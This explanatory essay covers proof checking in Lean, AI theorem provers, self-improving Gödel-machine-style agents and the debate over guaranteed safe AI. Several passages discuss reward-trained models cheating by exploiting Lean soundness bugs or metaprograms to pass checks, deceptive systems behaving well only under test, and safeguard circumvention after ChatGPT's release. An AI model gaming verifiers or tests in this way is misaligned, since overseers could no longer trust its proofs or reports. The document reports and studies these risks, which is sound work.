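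### Soundness bugs and a bet on Lean

Ramana Kumar, who worked on CakeML and Candle, recently used a bug in Lean's handling of nested inductive types to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar used the false result to publicise a company that works with Candle, and people who examined the disproof could find the trick.

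Other false proofs never reach the kernel. Lean lets users write programs that change how it reads their files, and these programs can turn off checking and add a statement to the list of accepted theorems. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a service for checking Lean proofs, gives an example in which the added "theorem" is False. The service's basic check accepts it. The tool lean4checker starts afresh and sends every statement through the kernel, so it rejects the false theorem. Another tool, Comparator, compares a finished proof with a trusted copy of the statement it was supposed to prove.

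In 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether these defences will hold against AI-generated proofs. One is a researcher in security and formal verification, and the other writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. The researcher wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. The loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice.

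The researcher expects AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. Models trained on rewards often learn to cheat, and a model that learned to fool both its human overseers and Lean could be dangerous well beyond mathematics. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and the researcher wonders whether its models found some of them while cheating in training. Based on security experience, the researcher also doubts that anyone can rule out every attack, since some exploit physical effects in computer chips that proofs about software don't cover.

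The Lean programmer agrees that models will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs, but expects experts to catch a false proof within two days. An exploit that gets past the kernel tends to look wrong when checked another way. If someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Comparator also exports the proof as plain data that can't run code, so investigators can examine it safely with many tools. The programmer worries more about size, because a small exploit could be hard to find in a proof of 100 million lines.

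The bet also counts a proof as flawed if its formal statement differs subtly from the claim it is supposed to express. The Lean programmer admits analysing this possibility less thoroughly. Even a fully verified kernel would correctly accept such a proof, because the proof establishes the statement as written.

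## Obstacles to self-proof in general-purpose programs

The programmers who built Milawa and the CakeML compiler designed them so that proofs about them would succeed, but most software isn't designed this way. A program that tried to prove facts about itself while writing code or driving a car would face obstacles that program A doesn't. Some are mathematical and will remain however fast computers become. Others are practical, and AI systems have recently reduced one of the largest, the effort of finding proofs.

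### Deciding for every program and proving for one

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends Turing's result about halting to any property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind.

The proof turns a procedure for deciding such a property into one for deciding halting. For example, a checker that could decide whether any given program returns 0 on every input could also be used to decide whether a program P halts. We would apply it to a new program that runs P, ignores the result and returns 0. This program returns 0 on every input if P halts, and otherwise runs forever.

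People sometimes conclude that nobody can verify software. But the theorems exclude only a single method that works for every program, and a proof about one particular program may be very easy:

```
def speed(reading):
    s = run(controller, reading, 1000)   # stop after 1000 steps
    if s in range(0, 51): return s
    return 0
```

This program always returns a whole number from 0 to 50. The call to `run` ends after at most 1000 steps. The program then returns `s` if it passes the test, and 0 otherwise. The proof does not depend on the code of `controller`, which could be any program. Without the step limit and the range test, the claim would be about `controller` itself, and no method can decide such a claim for every controller.

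Other programs are hard, but not impossible, to prove things about. For example, a program could try all positive whole numbers a, b, c and all whole numbers n above 2, and halt if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It runs forever, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. PA can't prove that a program searching for a contradiction in PA runs forever, but this follows from Gödel's theorem. Rice's theorem alone doesn't show that facts about any particular program are unprovable.

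### What a blind search costs

Program A tries every text up to the length set by its budget. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a budget of 100 symbols, there are about 50¹⁰⁰ texts, or 10¹⁷⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion texts a second would need about 10¹⁵² seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Each extra symbol multiplies the work by 50, and a useful budget would have to be far larger than 100.

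A guided prover avoids most of this work by proposing only steps that fit the current goal and dividing the goal into lemmas. Suppose a proof of 100 symbols splits into ten lemmas with proofs of 10 symbols each. If you already know the lemmas, a blind search for all ten proofs takes about 10 × 50¹⁰, or 10¹⁸, attempts, instead of 10¹⁷⁰ for the whole proof. The hard part is then guessing useful lemmas, which mathematicians do from experience and AI systems now do too.

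*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that works this way. An AI agent starts other agents on possible lemmas or alternative strategies, and those agents can start more. Each has its own workspace and returns only its result, such as a finished lemma or a counterexample, so failed attempts don't fill the first agent's limited memory. The first agent then decides which approaches to continue. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. Lean checks the final proof, and the agents can't change the statement they have to prove.

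### What AI systems could prove in 2026

In 2026 Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof establishes that a program searching for a counterexample would never halt. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. The result includes 29,500 intermediate theorems and is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, built the project's platform, which organises a large proof as a tree of linked statements that people and agents can work on in parallel.

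EasyProver uses an ordinary Anthropic model with no extra training. Its results on mathematics are close to perfect, but those on realistic code are lower:

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | Prove problems from a university mathematics competition | 669 of 672 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026 | Prove all the year's problems | 6 of 6 |
| NTP4VC | Prove or refute conditions from industrial code verification | 597 of 600 |
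| VERINA | Prove or refute statements about small programs | 189 of 189 |
| Aegis | Prove statements about programs translated from Rust, in 30 minutes each | 1,054 of 2,000 |

Ganguly and colleagues built Aegis because the older tests had become too easy. An agent solves programming puzzles in Rust, a tool translates the solutions into Lean, and another agent writes statements about them. Numbers in these programs have a fixed size, so an addition can overflow. A proof that a program always returns an answer must show that this never happens, even where the size limit has nothing to do with the puzzle. Some unproved statements may be false, since the second agent also writes false ones on purpose.

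Proofs about larger programs are harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write the functions of 43 software projects and prove that the functions met a total of 2,705 specifications. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building lemmas that several proofs could share, and some changes to the code broke proofs elsewhere. Writing the code themselves did help, because agents could choose simpler algorithms that were easier to verify.

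All these results depend on the proof checker being correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean display a short, bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

### What better provers change for program A

A guided prover can't simply replace A's blind search. A tries every text of at most k symbols, so PA can prove from A's code that "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ". A guided prover may miss a proof. If a program used one, PA could prove from its code only that "if the prover finds a proof, then φ", which isn't enough for Löb's theorem.

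The programmer can fix this by running the guided prover first, with a time limit, and running the blind search only if the prover fails. The program again returns 1 exactly when a short enough proof exists. For a large enough budget (nobody has calculated how large), such a proof exists, and a good prover could find it before the blind search begins.

This helps only when the search succeeds. If there is no proof, the program must finish the blind search before it can return 0, so a FairBot facing DefectBot would in practice never answer. If it stopped after an hour instead, that would show only that the prover had failed. A better prover could find a short failure certificate where one exists, but none exists for AntiBot.

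Better provers don't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because the general reflection principle that a program would need in order to trust its successor has no proof.

### Inputs, specifications and trained networks

Program A takes no input and tries to prove a three-word claim, but a program that acts in the world needs a model of that world. The proof about `speed` shows only that its value is between 0 and 50. Proving that a car using that value will stop in time would also require axioms about brakes, roads and sensors, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as those axioms.

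The program also needs a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) contains specifications for 500 real bug reports. In one report, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram because it had calculated the plot's edges from too few points. The specification requires that the box formed by the edges contain every point and that each side of the box touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program could draw a box a thousand times too large and still have a valid proof that it met the specification.

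Ma and colleagues had an AI agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, write its own specifications. Only 56% passed their audit, and the usual failure was incompleteness of this kind. The agent fixed no more bugs with these specifications than without any. When given correct specifications, it fixed 95.1% of the bugs instead of 85.0%. Ordinary testing could not replace a proof, since about a quarter of the patches that passed every test still failed on some other input.

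A trained neural network is harder to reason about than ordinary code. The program itself is simple. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called parameters, adds the results, applies a basic function and repeats. But what the network has learned is spread over all the parameters, with no readable rules, so a proof has to follow the arithmetic.

One way to prove bounds on a program's output is to replace each input with an interval and calculate an interval that must contain the output. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Omohundro shows that the calculated interval can be too wide even for x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The method treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it gives an output between −1 and 1, when the answer is always 0. Cutting the input interval in half halves the error, but doing this for every input of a network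 with 100 inputs gives 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. Better methods keep track of how values depend on one another, but they also require a lot of computation as networks grow.

People have therefore proved useful safety properties only for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified parts of an experimental system for avoiding aircraft collisions, whose networks had 300 hidden units each. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove the much narrower property that slight changes to one particular picture don't change its label. Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* expected interval bounds for a model of that size to be too wide to mean anything, because they already grow very wide for tiny networks on toy tasks.

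### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a general-purpose program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, known facts about the environment, and a utility function, such as expected total reward over the program's remaining lifetime. The program can contain a description of its own code without circularity, for the same reason that a quine can print its own source code.

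The machine works as follows:

1. The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. Each can propose a rewrite and build a proof line by line, using instructions that add only axioms, valid inferences and observed facts about the machine's state.
2. The searcher looks for a *target theorem*, which states that switching to the proposed rewrite at a certain time gives higher utility than carrying on with the present code.
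3. If it finds one and the time has not yet passed, it sets a "switch bit" from 0 to 1 and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The target theorem compares the utility of two states of the machine that differ only in the switch bit. This avoids the kind of spurious proof that made an agent take $5 instead of $10.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". The target theorem compares switching now with keeping the present code, which includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later, so it already implies that switching now beats waiting. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because the new program needn't be the best one possible and the comparison relies on axioms that Schmidhuber assumes only to be consistent. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

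The search is also slow. Schmidhuber's searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs, and gives longer techniques a smaller share of the time. This lets it find some long proofs by running short programs. It takes at most a constant factor longer than the best technique would take alone, but that factor can be enormous. If there are 50 possible instructions and the best technique is 20 instructions long, the factor is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. The machine could reduce it by rewriting its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is worthwhile.

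Schmidhuber considers the objection that, by Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements are provable. He replies that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas the machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. The machine also needn't calculate the two utilities, only show which is higher. For example, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher may be easy to justify. He accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, but adds that people can't do much about those either.

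Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Engineers routinely make such changes and keep those that work. If a program rewrites itself but keeps a proof searcher, proving that the rewrite is beneficial also requires overcoming the Löbian obstacle.

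Proof remains practical for narrower changes. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes AI agents that look for a faster version of existing code, together with a proof that both versions compute the same thing. The agents succeeded with single Lean functions and with whole applications. The old program serves as the specification for the new one, so nobody has to write a separate specification.

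### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine drops the requirement of proof. It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that stays fixed. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses its own failures and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

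After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, compared with 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' improvements included better editing tools and making several attempts, then choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the latest agent, which worked less well. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate gains would have rejected them.

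This suggests judging an agent by what its descendants achieve. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does this by measuring how productive a whole line of agents is. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal.

In the original system, a fixed procedure written by people determines what the agent improves. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. Their version did about as well at coding as the original, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, and also improved at other tasks. Its accuracy in predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 71%, although it started at 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing agents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

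Without a proof, a system can accept a change that scored higher only by chance. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires a statistical certificate for every change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports that when a system accepted every change that scored higher on a set of test tasks, 45.59% of the accepted changes made it worse. Scores vary by chance, and reusing the same tasks favours changes that happen to suit them.

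The TRUST method keeps a running measure of evidence for the new version. The evidence starts at 1, rises when the new version does better than the old one on a task, and falls when it does worse. If the new version is really worse by more than a set tolerance, the evidence stays at 1 or below on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. TRUST accepts the change only if the evidence passes such a threshold, which it adjusts each round to stay within an overall error limit. This cut the share of harmful changes to 2.78%, and final scores were higher.

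The guarantee is still much weaker than a proof. It limits the average proportion of bad changes, so with a limit of 5%, up to five of every 100 accepted changes could be bad on average. It also assumes a bound on the bias from reusing tasks and covers only what the score measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if the tests leave out safety, repeated self-improvement could make unsafe behaviour worse. Its agents ran in isolated environments with time limits.

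### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers think no kind of testing is sufficient for powerful AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to provide a guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. Where a full proof is infeasible, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

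Their best argument is that tests can find failures but can't rule them out. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may be more skilled than testers, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4%.

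Goldhaber and Omohundro add that attackers will soon use AI to find every flaw in today's software, and that AI can also write verified replacements. In 2024 they reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates in about two years, and the results of 2026 have confirmed this.

The best argument on the other side is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and good descriptions of the world are much harder to get than proofs. Cars and drones don't come with proofs that they will never crash, because their sensors are unreliable and nobody can list every situation they might face. The most serious dangers are even harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what a virus made from it would do in a human body. Even with a proof that a machine was safe, someone would still have to confirm that it was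 built exactly as the proof assumed.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, supports the research but doubts that it can guarantee safety. He argues that safety depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on the system itself. As an exercise, he asks what specification would stop a biology laboratory from doing anything dangerous without stopping legitimate research. Another commenter, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, recalled that researchers there needed decades to define much simpler concepts.

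Omohundro replies that a proof needs only limits that are certain to contain what really happens, not an exact simulation. He says a huge neural network can write a small program or control policy for the task, along with a proof that it is safe, so nobody has to verify the network itself. If the network can't do this, he thinks it shouldn't be allowed to act in a dangerous setting. This is the same idea as in `speed`, where the proof holds whatever the controller does. One critic thought that applying this rule to every dangerous use would make AI "cripplingly uncompetitive". Omohundro concedes that an attacker can undermine a model's assumptions, for example by tampering with the steel that an engineer's calculations rely on, so the models would have to cover such attacks too.

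The advances in theorem proving help with only one of the three components. Ma and colleagues found that specifications were the bottleneck even for ordinary bug fixes, which don't require modelling physics. For now, formal guarantees are most convincing for software whose purpose is easy to state, such as a compiler or a proof checker.

Hatfield-Dodds also bet a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked. To win, the co-author needs a verified design and at least three working locks by the end of 2026, and experts must then fail to pick them by the end of 2027. The co-author later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started.
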